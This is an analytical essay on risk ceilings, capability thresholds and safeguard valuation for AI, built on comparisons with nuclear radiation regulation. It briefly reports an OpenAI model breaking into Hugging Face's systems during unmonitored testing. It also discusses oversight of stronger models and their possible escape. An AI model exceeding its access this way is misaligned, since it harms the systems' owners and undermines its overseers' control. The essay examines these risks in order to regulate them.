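Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly choose ceilings by looking at risks that people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

HSE's comparison with driving relied on accepted risks, but drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves. In 1969 Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Someone who dies in an engineered epidemic may never have used AI. Many people also don't know how large their everyday risks are, so taking those risks is weak evidence that they find them acceptable.

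Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other regulators, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. A regulator who copies a limit still has to choose whose to copy, and that choice can change the limit 100,000-fold.

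Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to catastrophes. If everyone on Earth faced a 1 in a million risk of dying because of AI each year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a 1 in a million chance each year that everybody dies. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would regard the second as much worse.

Some regulators respond by lowering the ceiling faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Extended to an epidemic that kills 100,000, the rule would allow 1 in 10 trillion. Specialists in 2025 put the probability of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3 percent a year, which is 30 billion times higher. No one could collect evidence showing that an AI system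 adds as little risk as the extended rule requires.

Cost-benefit analysis at least accounts for what people get in return for the risk. Maritime regulators are among the few who have used it systematically. They used company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculated aviation's revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $1 billion, an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue could cause 50 deaths a year, and it could raise that ceiling by raising its prices. Revenue also leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless think that AI may need a cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

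### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

A company cannot measure deaths per year by testing a model. Koessler and colleagues propose working back from a tolerable risk to a capability threshold. This requires a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm. Reaching the threshold triggers safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down.

Starting from risk has several advantages over choosing capability thresholds directly. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars provides a common unit, so thresholds for hacking and biology can be set at the same level of risk. A company that has set its acceptable level of risk in advance cannot easily decide, after seeing the test results, that whatever it found is acceptable. It also has to consider how likely a disaster is. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked only whether a capability could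 cause one. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk estimates alone, mainly because there are so few past incidents to base them on. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack and how. A strict rule would make the estimates less reliable by rewarding low ones, since a company that wants to release a model can pick favourable assumptions that nobody can disprove. Asking separate experts about each stage of an attack makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate. For now, Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could trigger a duty to notify the board or the regulator, or to run further tests, instead of an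 automatic ban.

The ceiling also needs a defined scope. A one-year window suits a company's planning, but it would exclude a weapon that takes three years to build. If the ceiling applies to marginal risk, the rule must specify what the baseline includes. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

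A ceiling for each company doesn't limit the total either. If ten companies each add 0.01 expected attacks a year, all of them comply with a ceiling of 0.01, but together they add 0.1. The ICRP addresses the same problem by recommending a constraint for each source of radiation, set below the dose limit, so that a person exposed to several sources stays within the limit. AI regulators could likewise set a total and divide it among developers.

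### A worked example

Suppose that terrorists attempt a type of attack 20 times a year and that, without AI, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02 a year, which is one every 50 years. If society will tolerate at most 0.01 more successes a year, AI can be allowed to raise the chance of success per attempt to 0.15 percent. The capability threshold should then be set at the point where a model increases an attacker's chance of success by half.

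In general, if *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance of success without AI and *T* the tolerable number of extra successes, the largest tolerable proportional increase is

*u = T / (n × p)*

With 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the same tolerance allows only a 5 percent increase. The table shows *u* for a wider range of guesses, with *T* fixed at 0.01.

| Attempts a year | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
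|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000% | 500% | 50% |
| 20 | 500% | 50% | 5% |
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The threshold varies 10,000-fold even though society's tolerance stays the same. Ranges this wide are hard to avoid because successful attacks are too rare for us to estimate *p*, and investigators may never hear of failed attempts.

The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If AI leads to five more attempts a year, those alone use up half of the tolerance. The chance of success per attempt can then rise by only a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, because 25 attempts at 0.12 percent already give 0.03 expected successes a year.

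Small increases are also hard to detect. The largest laboratory trial with novices had fewer than 80 people in each group. At its baseline success rate, researchers would need about 1,100 people per group to reliably detect a 50 percent increase in that rate, and about 90,000 to detect a 5 percent increase.

Stating the ceiling in percentage points removes the need to guess *p*, because the tolerable rise is then *T / n*, or 0.05 points for 20 attempts a year. But researchers would have to know how many percentage points a model adds to the chance of success in a real attack, and a trial on harmless stand-in tasks can at best suggest a ratio.

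A regulator that uses this method should therefore calculate the threshold for the full range of plausible guesses and publish the resulting range. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the guesses, particularly for the number of attempts. If a model exceeds the threshold under most of the guesses, the case for safeguards is strong. If the answer depends on a single guess, the regulator should say so and explain why it chose that guess.

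The tolerance of 0.01 is generous. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, a tolerance of 0.01 is 10,000 times the most lenient level that other industries accept for an accident of that size, which is 1 in a million. Those levels often apply to a single site or activity, so some difference may be reasonable. But a tolerance of 1 in a million would allow AI to improve attackers' chances by only 0.005 percent, which is too little to measure. A regulator therefore has to accept more risk than other industries do, require safeguards without waiting for a measured increase, or demand proof that no company can supply.

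### What has followed

A few months after Koessler and colleagues published their scheme, the OECD and researchers in Oxford surveyed 166 experts on up to 98 statements about thresholds (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The experts generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and wanted them to be externally verifiable. They agreed that thresholds need a justification but not on what it should be. Most thought a company should disclose when it exceeds a threshold, but they were divided on what else it should do. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, but some participants volunteered doubts.

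The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes part of the idea a formal commitment. Companies that sign it agree to write down their criteria for judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each such risk, they define tiers based on capabilities and may add risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. They must also justify the tiers, include a safety margin, and restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination" and tiers for the Code's four main risks, which are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

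The Code requires criteria but leaves the acceptable level to each company. The companies' own frameworks do not supply a probability either.

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | Standard the safeguards must meet | Limit on probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities, or how heavily people rely on a model | A "strong argument" for safety | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
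| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | An adequate safety case | None | Internal governance body |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Neither specifies how likely such a disaster must be before the risk is intolerable. Google DeepMind describes several of its capability levels by the additional expected harm they would cause, which implies multiplying probability by severity, but it does not quantify that harm.

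Anthropic has moved away from a fixed ceiling. In its first policy, it promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the strictest standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

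Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause might not lower the total risk. But Koessler and colleagues warned that this reasoning about competitors could make every company reckless. As a check, Anthropic now requires itself to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on competitors' actions, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. OpenAI may likewise relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

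OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company did not yet know what those safeguards would be. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused work on Astra and began to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20 percent more computation. On September 3, it released Astra with significantly stronger protections.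 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

The threshold led to a pause and better safeguards, but a single company judged whether the model had crossed it, decided which safeguards were sufficient and approved the release. That company can also misjudge a model. A different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing while nobody was monitoring it. Constantin reports that this happened because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

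### Numbers for loss of control

Some researchers want AI companies to state a probability for the worst outcome. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with people losing control of the Earth. It is named after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. After interviewing Compton in 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of a bomb destroying the Earth had been more than about 3 in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

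Tegmark puts the Compton constant above 90 percent, which is at least 300,000 times Compton's ceiling. He bases this partly on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which he and three colleagues studied how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated that when the stronger model has a large advantage in general ability, oversight succeeds 52 percent of the time in a debate but only 9 percent in a war game. This is useful evidence that supervision gets harder as the gap widens. To estimate the probability of losing control of the Earth from these results, one also has to assume that developers would rely on this kind of oversight, that the stronger model would try to escape, and that nobody could correct the failure afterwards.

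Compton's own figure shows how a precise number can mislead. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been such a probability. The physicists had calculated that burning air would lose heat faster than it produced heat, so the atmosphere could not ignite if they understood the physics correctly. The remaining danger was that they had made a mistake, and the calculation could not show how likely that was.

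In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed how much this matters for small risks. Let *r* be the risk if a safety argument is sound, *e* the chance that the argument contains a serious error, and *f* the risk if it does. Then

*total risk = (1 − e) × r + e × f*

An argument that the risk is 1 in a billion may itself be wrong. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, and the risk would then be 1 in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Arguments about the behaviour of advanced AI are less secure than wartime nuclear physics, so a developer's claim that the risk is 1 in a billion deserves little trust.

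These objections apply to estimates of risk. A ceiling is a choice about how much risk to tolerate, so it can be exact even if nobody knows how large the risk is. If the ceiling for loss of control is 1 in a million and credible estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10, the developer has failed to meet it whichever estimate is right. If the estimates range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, they fall on both sides of the ceiling, and the outcome depends on whether the developer has to prove safety or the regulator has to prove danger. A rule with a numerical ceiling therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. It should also require a range of estimates, because requiring a single figure encourages false precision.

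### Who may choose the number

The British bands grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear plant, Sizewell B. Its leader, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish its views on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment. HSE published them in 1988 and issued a revised version in 1992. The NRC also consulted the public about its safety goals. The agencies made the final choice, but people who would live near the reactors could see the number and object to it.

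Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate group to set thresholds, because AI companies collect the revenue from a model while other people bear much of the risk. The experts in the 2024 survey generally wanted several groups to take part, rather than companies or governments setting thresholds alone. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, though under its current policy its own executives usually decide.

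Governments have conflicts of interest as well. They may want the economic or military advantages of a more capable model, and they answer only to their own citizens. A national regulator that sets a ceiling on the risk of epidemics or loss of control sets it for 8 billion people, most of whom have no vote in that country. An international body could recommend a ceiling, as the ICRP does for radiation, and leave each country to put it into law. Countries could refuse, but people everywhere would have a common figure to hold their governments to.

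The ceiling should also depend on whether the people at risk have consented. American rules allow a radiation worker 50 times the yearly dose that a licensed operation may give a member of the public, partly because the worker has chosen the job and earns a wage. AI companies' employees and customers have made a similar choice, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill have not, so their ceiling should be closer to the public's than to the worker's.

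A public authority can choose the tolerable risk, independent experts can estimate how much risk a model adds, and the company can decide which safeguards to use. Until governments set the tolerable risk, companies will keep setting it implicitly, because every release of a capable model accepts some probability of harm. If companies published the probability they were willing to accept, other people could at least dispute it.

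## Deciding how far below the ceiling to push

ALARA requires operators to keep reducing radiation doses below the legal limit, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The NRC's rule has long been a price, the most a plant has to spend to avert one person-rem. The NRC says many plants spent well beyond that. In 2026 it proposed to abolish ALARA, although the price would remain in its guidance. An AI company whose model is already below the ceiling must also decide when to stop adding safeguards.

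### How ALARA is supposed to work

Before a job that will expose workers, a plant's radiation staff list the ways to reduce the dose. For each measure, they estimate the cost and the person-rem it would avert, then divide the cost by the person-rem. They adopt only the measures that cost less per person-rem than the price set for averting one.

The NRC values each person-rem averted at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or roughly $7,000 today. Suppose a crew has to repair a pump. Lead shielding would cost $30,000 and avert 10 person-rem, or $3,000 per person-rem, so the plant should install it. If the only option were a robot that averted the same dose for $100,000, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem. That is more than the NRC's figure, so the crew could do the work by hand as long as each worker stayed within the dose limit.

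The staff have to judge each measure by what it adds. If thinner shielding would cost $30,000 and avert 10 person-rem, and thicker shielding would cost $60,000 and avert 13, the thicker shielding averages about $4,600 per person-rem, which looks acceptable. But the extra $30,000 averts only 3 person-rem, at $10,000 each, so the plant should buy the thinner shielding. The staff must also subtract any dose the measure itself causes. If workers receive 4 person-rem while installing the thinner shielding, it averts a net 6 person-rem, at $5,000 each, which barely passes.

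### Where the price comes from

The NRC explains the calculation in a guidance document called NUREG-1530. It multiplies the *value of a statistical life* by the risk of fatal cancer from one rem:

*price per person-rem = $9 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200*

The value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person. The risk figure counts only fatal cancers, so it is lower than the earlier figure of one cancer per 1,000 person-rem.

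At this price, the shielding costs about $5 million per death averted and the robot about $17 million.

The calculation depends on the linear model. If the true slope at low doses were half as steep, the price should be $2,600, and if there were a threshold, averting doses below it would be worth nothing. But an error in the slope changes the value of every measure by the same proportion, so a plant can rank its options correctly without settling the dispute over low doses. The shielding is a better buy than the robot whatever the slope is, and the slope affects only how far down the ranking the plant should keep buying.

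The price has changed more because of economics than biology. The NRC used $1,000 per person-rem from 1975 and $2,000 from 1995. The price later rose to $5,200 because the value placed on a life tripled, from $3 million to $9 million, while the risk estimate fell slightly.

### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law gives more weight to safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, not just slightly greater than the benefit.

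The court did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the Sizewell B inquiry, the safety regulator HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. It suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If the NRC doubled its price to $10,400 per person-rem, the plant would have to buy the robot. A factor of 10 would require the plant to spend up to $52,000 per person-rem.

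The two countries differ less than these factors suggest, because British officials start from a lower value for preventing a death, about £2 million. Tripling that gives £6 million, which is not far from the American figure.

A factor that rises with the risk is practical because it makes operators just below the ceiling spend heavily and lets those far below it stop early, with no abrupt change in the duty in between. The factor also protects people if the operator has underestimated the benefit of a precaution. But without a published number, "gross" is as vague as "reasonable", and inspectors and operators can argue about it for just as long.

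### How American plants lost the stopping point

The ICRP first asked in 1959 for doses to be "as low as practicable" and later changed the wording to stress what was reasonable. In 1977 it warned that the linear assumption was deliberately cautious and that the real risk at low doses might be smaller.

The NRC now says that practice moved the other way. Plant operators set their own dollar values for averting dose, which varied widely and were generally well above the commission's. Over time, available ways of reducing dose came to seem compulsory, even when they averted very little. The commission attributes this partly to the threat of enforcement, which is plausible because an inspector may fault a plant for leaving out a precaution but has no reason to fault it for taking too many.

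Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, likewise told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice had forced companies into ever stricter measures, partly because people disagree about what is reasonable.

Doses did fall a long way. According to *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, only 22 percent of monitored personnel at Energy Department sites received a measurable dose in 2023. Those who did averaged 50 millirem, 1 percent of the limit. At commercial reactors in 2022, 58 percent of monitored people received no measurable dose and nobody received more than 3 rem. Wagner and colleagues conclude that "reasonably achievable" has come to mean "as low as possible".

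Low doses alone do not prove that, since cheap and sensible precautions would also lower them. The NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem gives a better test. At that price, eliminating a 50-millirem dose is worth 0.05 × $5,200, or $260, and an extra day of planning or training for that worker would probably cost more. Eliminating a full 5-rem dose would justify spending up to $26,000. Applying the price therefore directs spending toward the workers with the highest doses, and a plant that spends heavily on workers at 50 millirem is no longer applying it.

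Even so, some of the spending above the NRC's price may make commercial sense. A skilled welder who reaches a company's internal dose limit may have to stop mid-repair, and a day's delay in restarting a reactor is expensive. A plant can therefore have good reason to pay $20,000 to avert a person-rem, and such spending does not show that regulators demanded too much.

### The executive order and the Idaho report

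On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which the NRC would require no further reduction. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. The order is part of a plan to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

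In the Idaho report, which followed in July, Wagner and colleagues proposed keeping the annual limit for workers at 5 rem, ending every requirement to reduce doses further below it, and considering a limit of 10 rem later. They also proposed raising the public limit from 0.1 to 0.5 rem a year. They argued that studies had generally found no statistically significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. But most of those studies were too small to detect the harm the linear model predicts.

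Their case for the higher public limit is even weaker. They compare it with the average American's dose of 0.62 rem a year, most of which comes from sources that the limit excludes. The NRC calculates that 0.1 rem a year for 70 years raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, normally about 20 percent, by 0.35 percentage points. By the same method, 0.5 rem a year would add 1.75 points, or about one extra cancer death for every 57 people exposed at the limit for life. The limit has to be acceptable for people who receive that much, even though few would.

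The Energy Department, which sets the rules for its own nuclear sites, acted first. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* describes a memo of 9 January 2026 that announced the end of ALARA at those sites, citing economic burdens and the scientific evidence. The department kept its dose limits but, according to the law firm Pillsbury, adopted no direct replacement for ALARA.

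### What the NRC proposed

In March, E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that a draft of the NRC's rule would drop both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The version the commission released on 1 July was more moderate. The commission rejected a single limit with no duties below it, because there was no scientific consensus on a dose that causes no cancer. It kept the "linear dose response model" and objected only to strict adherence to the no-threshold part, which it blamed for efforts to reduce trivial doses.

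| | Rules in force | Idaho report, 2025 | NRC proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for workers | 5 rem | 5 rem, perhaps 10 later | 5 rem, with planned extensions |
| Annual limit for the public | 0.1 rem | 0.5 rem | 0.1 rem, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Duty below the limit | ALARA | None | Graded approach |

Under the graded approach, a plant must train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. If a job requires a worker to exceed the annual limit of 5 rem, the plant may use a new "planned occupational dose limit extension", which still caps the worker's dose over several years. The NRC already requires the training and monitoring, so existing plants could continue their current programmes.

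Between these levels, forthcoming guidance would let a plant compare a measure's cost with the $5,200 figure. If the measure cost more than that per person-rem, the plant would have an accepted reason to leave it out. ALARA uses the same procedure, but it obliges a plant to adopt a measure that passes the test. The new duty is only to give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit, so a plant could argue that it had met this duty without buying a cheap measure that would lower its workers' doses from 2 rem to 1.

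The guidance would call for a cost-benefit analysis only when a member of the public might receive at least 25 millirem a year. Averting one person's dose of 20 millirem is worth about $100, so it makes sense to ignore a dose that small. But if 10,000 people each received 20 millirem a year, averting their combined dose of 200 person-rem would be worth more than $1 million a year, and the plant would still not have to analyse it. The NRC responds that plants calculate the dose to a hypothetical person who eats local food and spends a lot of time nearby, so real neighbours receive much less. That is reassuring for a single plant in the countryside, but less so if companies build many small reactors near towns.

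The NRC would also raise the level at which it restricts radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. It estimates that the lifetime risk of fatal cancer for someone exposed at that level would rise from 3.5 to 8.7 in 10,000. The Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities and found that none caused a dose above 10 millirem from releases into the air and that most caused less than 1. Those facilities did not need the higher level, so it would mainly help designers of new ones.

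The rule is not yet final, and ALARA still applies to the plants, hospitals and laboratories that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed the final version for 23 November, exactly 18 months after the executive order. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives a later date, 17 February 2027. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the commission has to answer the significant ones before it finishes, so the details could still change.

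### The case for keeping ALARA

Opponents fear that doses will creep up toward the limits once nobody has to justify them. They also distrust the motive for changing the rules. The American Institute of Physics quotes Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who objects to rules shaped by the executive branch and by companies that would profit from them. Forté's organisation sees no technical or practical basis for changing how the NRC uses the linear model or ALARA. Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat who co-sponsored the 2024 law that overhauled nuclear regulation, told E&E News that she opposed weakening standards for the sake of speed.

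The NRC's recent history supports some of this distrust. By the time it rejected the hormesis petitions in 2021, commenters had complained that ALARA was expensive and held back new designs. The commission replied that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. Five years later it stands by that description but says practice has departed from it. It changed its policy after the president ordered a review, which is a reason to want figures from the plants as well as the regulator's general experience, though its account of the overspending may still be accurate.

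The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, answers in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that the proposal does not change the dose limits and that clear rules help engineers design for safety. On the risk of rising doses, McDermott reports the commission's view that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Nieh also expects little change at the existing large reactors. Companies designing smaller ones would benefit most.

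The annual limits stay the same, but the extensions for workers and the exceptions for the public would allow some people to exceed them. The limit for workers, 5 rem, is also well above 1 rem, the highest that any cancer threshold is likely to be. It is tolerable largely because hardly any workers receive doses near it. On the linear model that the NRC has kept, a year at 5 rem carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 340, compared with about 1 in 34,000 for a worker who receives 50 millirem.

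The commission projects that the reform will save industry about $9.5 million a year. It prices each person-rem of exposure at $5,200, so an additional 1,800 person-rem a year would cancel the savings. If 100,000 workers shared that dose, each would receive only 18 millirem more. The reform therefore pays for itself only if doses hardly rise, so it is essential to keep publishing dose figures.

The NRC could have dealt with the overspending through a smaller change, by keeping ALARA and writing the price into the rule. Plants would have to adopt any measure below the price, and inspectors could not demand one above it. The commission considered only clarifying what ALARA means, but concluded that this would not last. Its doubts about guidance are reasonable, because it had published a price for decades without stopping the drift. But a binding price is stronger than a clarification, and it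 would preserve the duty to make cheap reductions, which the linear model supports at any dose.

### A price for reducing AI risk

The same procedure can put a value on an AI safeguard. If a disaster would kill *N* people and a measure lowers its yearly probability by *Δp*, then at $9 million per statistical life

*value per year = $9 million × N × Δp*

For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the results are as follows.

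| Reduction in yearly probability | Expected deaths averted per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $90 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $9 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | $0.9 million |

A safeguard that costs $20 million a year is well worth its cost in the first row but not in the last, and a regulator could not reliably determine from existing evidence about AI which row applies. If both are possible, the safeguard is worth its cost when the chance of the larger reduction is above about 21 percent. At even odds it is worth $45 million a year on average, so the regulator should require it now and pay for research into how well it works. At those odds, learning which row applies before deciding would be worth up to about $9.5 million a year, because half the time it would save the cost of a nearly useless safeguard.

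Radiation staff have an easier task. They can measure how much dose the shielding averts, and the disputed dose-response curve affects only the price put on each unit of averted dose, which is the same for every measure. With AI, the reduction in risk is a guess, and it may be wrong by a different factor for each safeguard. An analyst who overestimates monitoring and underestimates access controls can rank them in the wrong order, as well as misjudge when to stop adding safeguards.

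Reactor accidents are a closer precedent, because engineers have to estimate how often they happen. In the earlier example of a power failure, a large release of 1 million person-rem was estimated to happen 2 × 10^-7 times a year, or 0.2 person-rem a year on average. Preventing it completely would therefore be worth only about $1,000 a year, not counting contaminated land. The price per person-rem is the least uncertain part of that calculation. If the backup generators often failed from a shared cause, for example, the release would be almost six times as frequent, and preventing it would be worth nearly $6,000 a year.

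It can help to start from a safeguard's cost and work out how much risk it would have to remove to justify that cost. OpenAI's closer monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computation. If a run cost $1 billion, the monitoring would cost $200 million. That would be worthwhile if it averted about 22 expected deaths, which for a disaster that kills 100,000 people means lowering the probability by 1 in 4,500. Experts may still disagree about whether monitoring achieves that, but they would at least be disagreeing about a single number. The monitoring may also prevent smaller, more frequent harms, in which case it could avert fewer deaths and still justify its cost.

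Another way around the problem is to find an AI equivalent of the person-rem, something measurable that probably falls with the risk. For misuse, it could be the proportion of skilled testers who get past a model's safeguards. Suppose that one filter costs $5 million and lowers that proportion from 10 to 2 percent, while a second costs another $15 million and lowers it from 2 to 1 percent. The first costs about $0.6 million per percentage point and the second $15 million. A company should buy the first before the second, even if nobody knows how many deaths a percentage point represents. The ranking is reliable only if the testers resemble real attackers, and the company would have to repeat the tests as attackers adapt.

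AI companies' current frameworks are closer to the NRC's graded approach than to ALARA, because a company that has met the requirements for one capability threshold may have no further duty until its model reaches the next. This approach is clear and easy to inspect, but it lets companies skip inexpensive safeguards that would reduce risk further. A regulator could also require companies to adopt any safeguard that costs less than a published price per death prevented, or per unit of reduction in a substitute measure such as the testers' success rate.

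A nuclear utility that underspends on protection may also face an inspector, while an AI company that does so often gains an advantage over its competitors. AI companies are therefore more likely to stop reducing risk too early than too late, at least for catastrophic risks. This favours a British factor for those risks, perhaps rising from 2 to 10 as the estimated risk approaches the ceiling. At a factor of 10, the safeguard in the table's first row would justify spending up to $900 million a year. The regulator should publish the factor separately from the risk estimate so that nobody adds the same caution twice.

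### Jones's estimate for extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what society as a whole should pay, starting from a value of about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the country gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk can be justified even if people place no value on future generations.

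For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, thousands of times more than the $90 million in the table. Most of the difference comes from the size of the disaster. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $9 million, spending $300 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by about 1 in 10,000. Jones's figure is therefore reasonable if AI has a several percent chance of causing extinction and money can remove even a hundredth of that danger.

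The second of those beliefs is harder to support. Nobody has measured how much existential risk an additional billion dollars removes, and the first billion may remove far more than the last. Also, most of the 4 percent in the pandemic comparison was economic activity that people gave up rather than direct spending. A similar sacrifice for AI might mainly mean slower development.

The value of a statistical life is also less suitable here than for a pump repair. Economists derive it from how people trade money against small risks, such as the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs. People who don't have $9 million can't pay it to avoid certain death, so the figure becomes less meaningful as the risk grows. It also counts each death separately and leaves out any additional loss if nobody survived, which could make the true value much higher.

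Even if 1 percent of GDP is the right total, a regulator cannot use it to decide which safeguards to require. The money could go to a project that removes no risk while a company leaves out a $5 million filter that would have stopped most attackers. The regulator still has to check that each safeguard is worth its cost, starting with those that give the most protection per dollar.

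## Counting what precaution cost in radiation and may cost in AI

A regulator who approves safeguards one at a time may never see their combined cost. Critics of radiation protection believe that this cost has been enormous and that the safeguards have also caused deaths. They argue that the linear model led regulators and the public to believe that no dose is safe, and that ALARA turned this belief into a duty to keep spending. According to these critics, nuclear plants became too expensive to build, so utilities went on burning coal, and after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan moved people out of their homes to avoid doses that would have done most of them little harm.

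### The critics' case at its strongest

The case depends on how deadly the alternatives to nuclear power are. In *TESTIMONY* to the US House of Representatives, Ted Nordhaus said that air pollution kills 200,000 people a year in the United States and that power generation causes a substantial share of that pollution. He is president of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power.

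Lang (2017) gives the largest estimate of what the world lost. Nuclear construction costs fell quickly until the late 1960s, then began to rise. Lang calculates that if the early trend had continued, nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does, and the additional plants would have replaced coal and gas and prevented up to 9.5 million deaths.

The critics also plausibly explain how a rule that demands only "reasonable" precautions could become so expensive. Seel and Stein argue that adding another layer of protection is often cheaper for plants than convincing the regulator that it is unnecessary.

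Lang's estimate is a long extrapolation. Economists describe falling costs with a *learning rate*, the percentage by which the cost drops each time total capacity doubles. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost falls to a tenth after about 10 doublings, when the industry is more than 1,000 times its original size. At 6 percent, which some industry guidelines assume, that takes about 37 doublings. Critics who distrust extrapolating in a straight line from high radiation doses to low ones also have reason to distrust Lang's curve.

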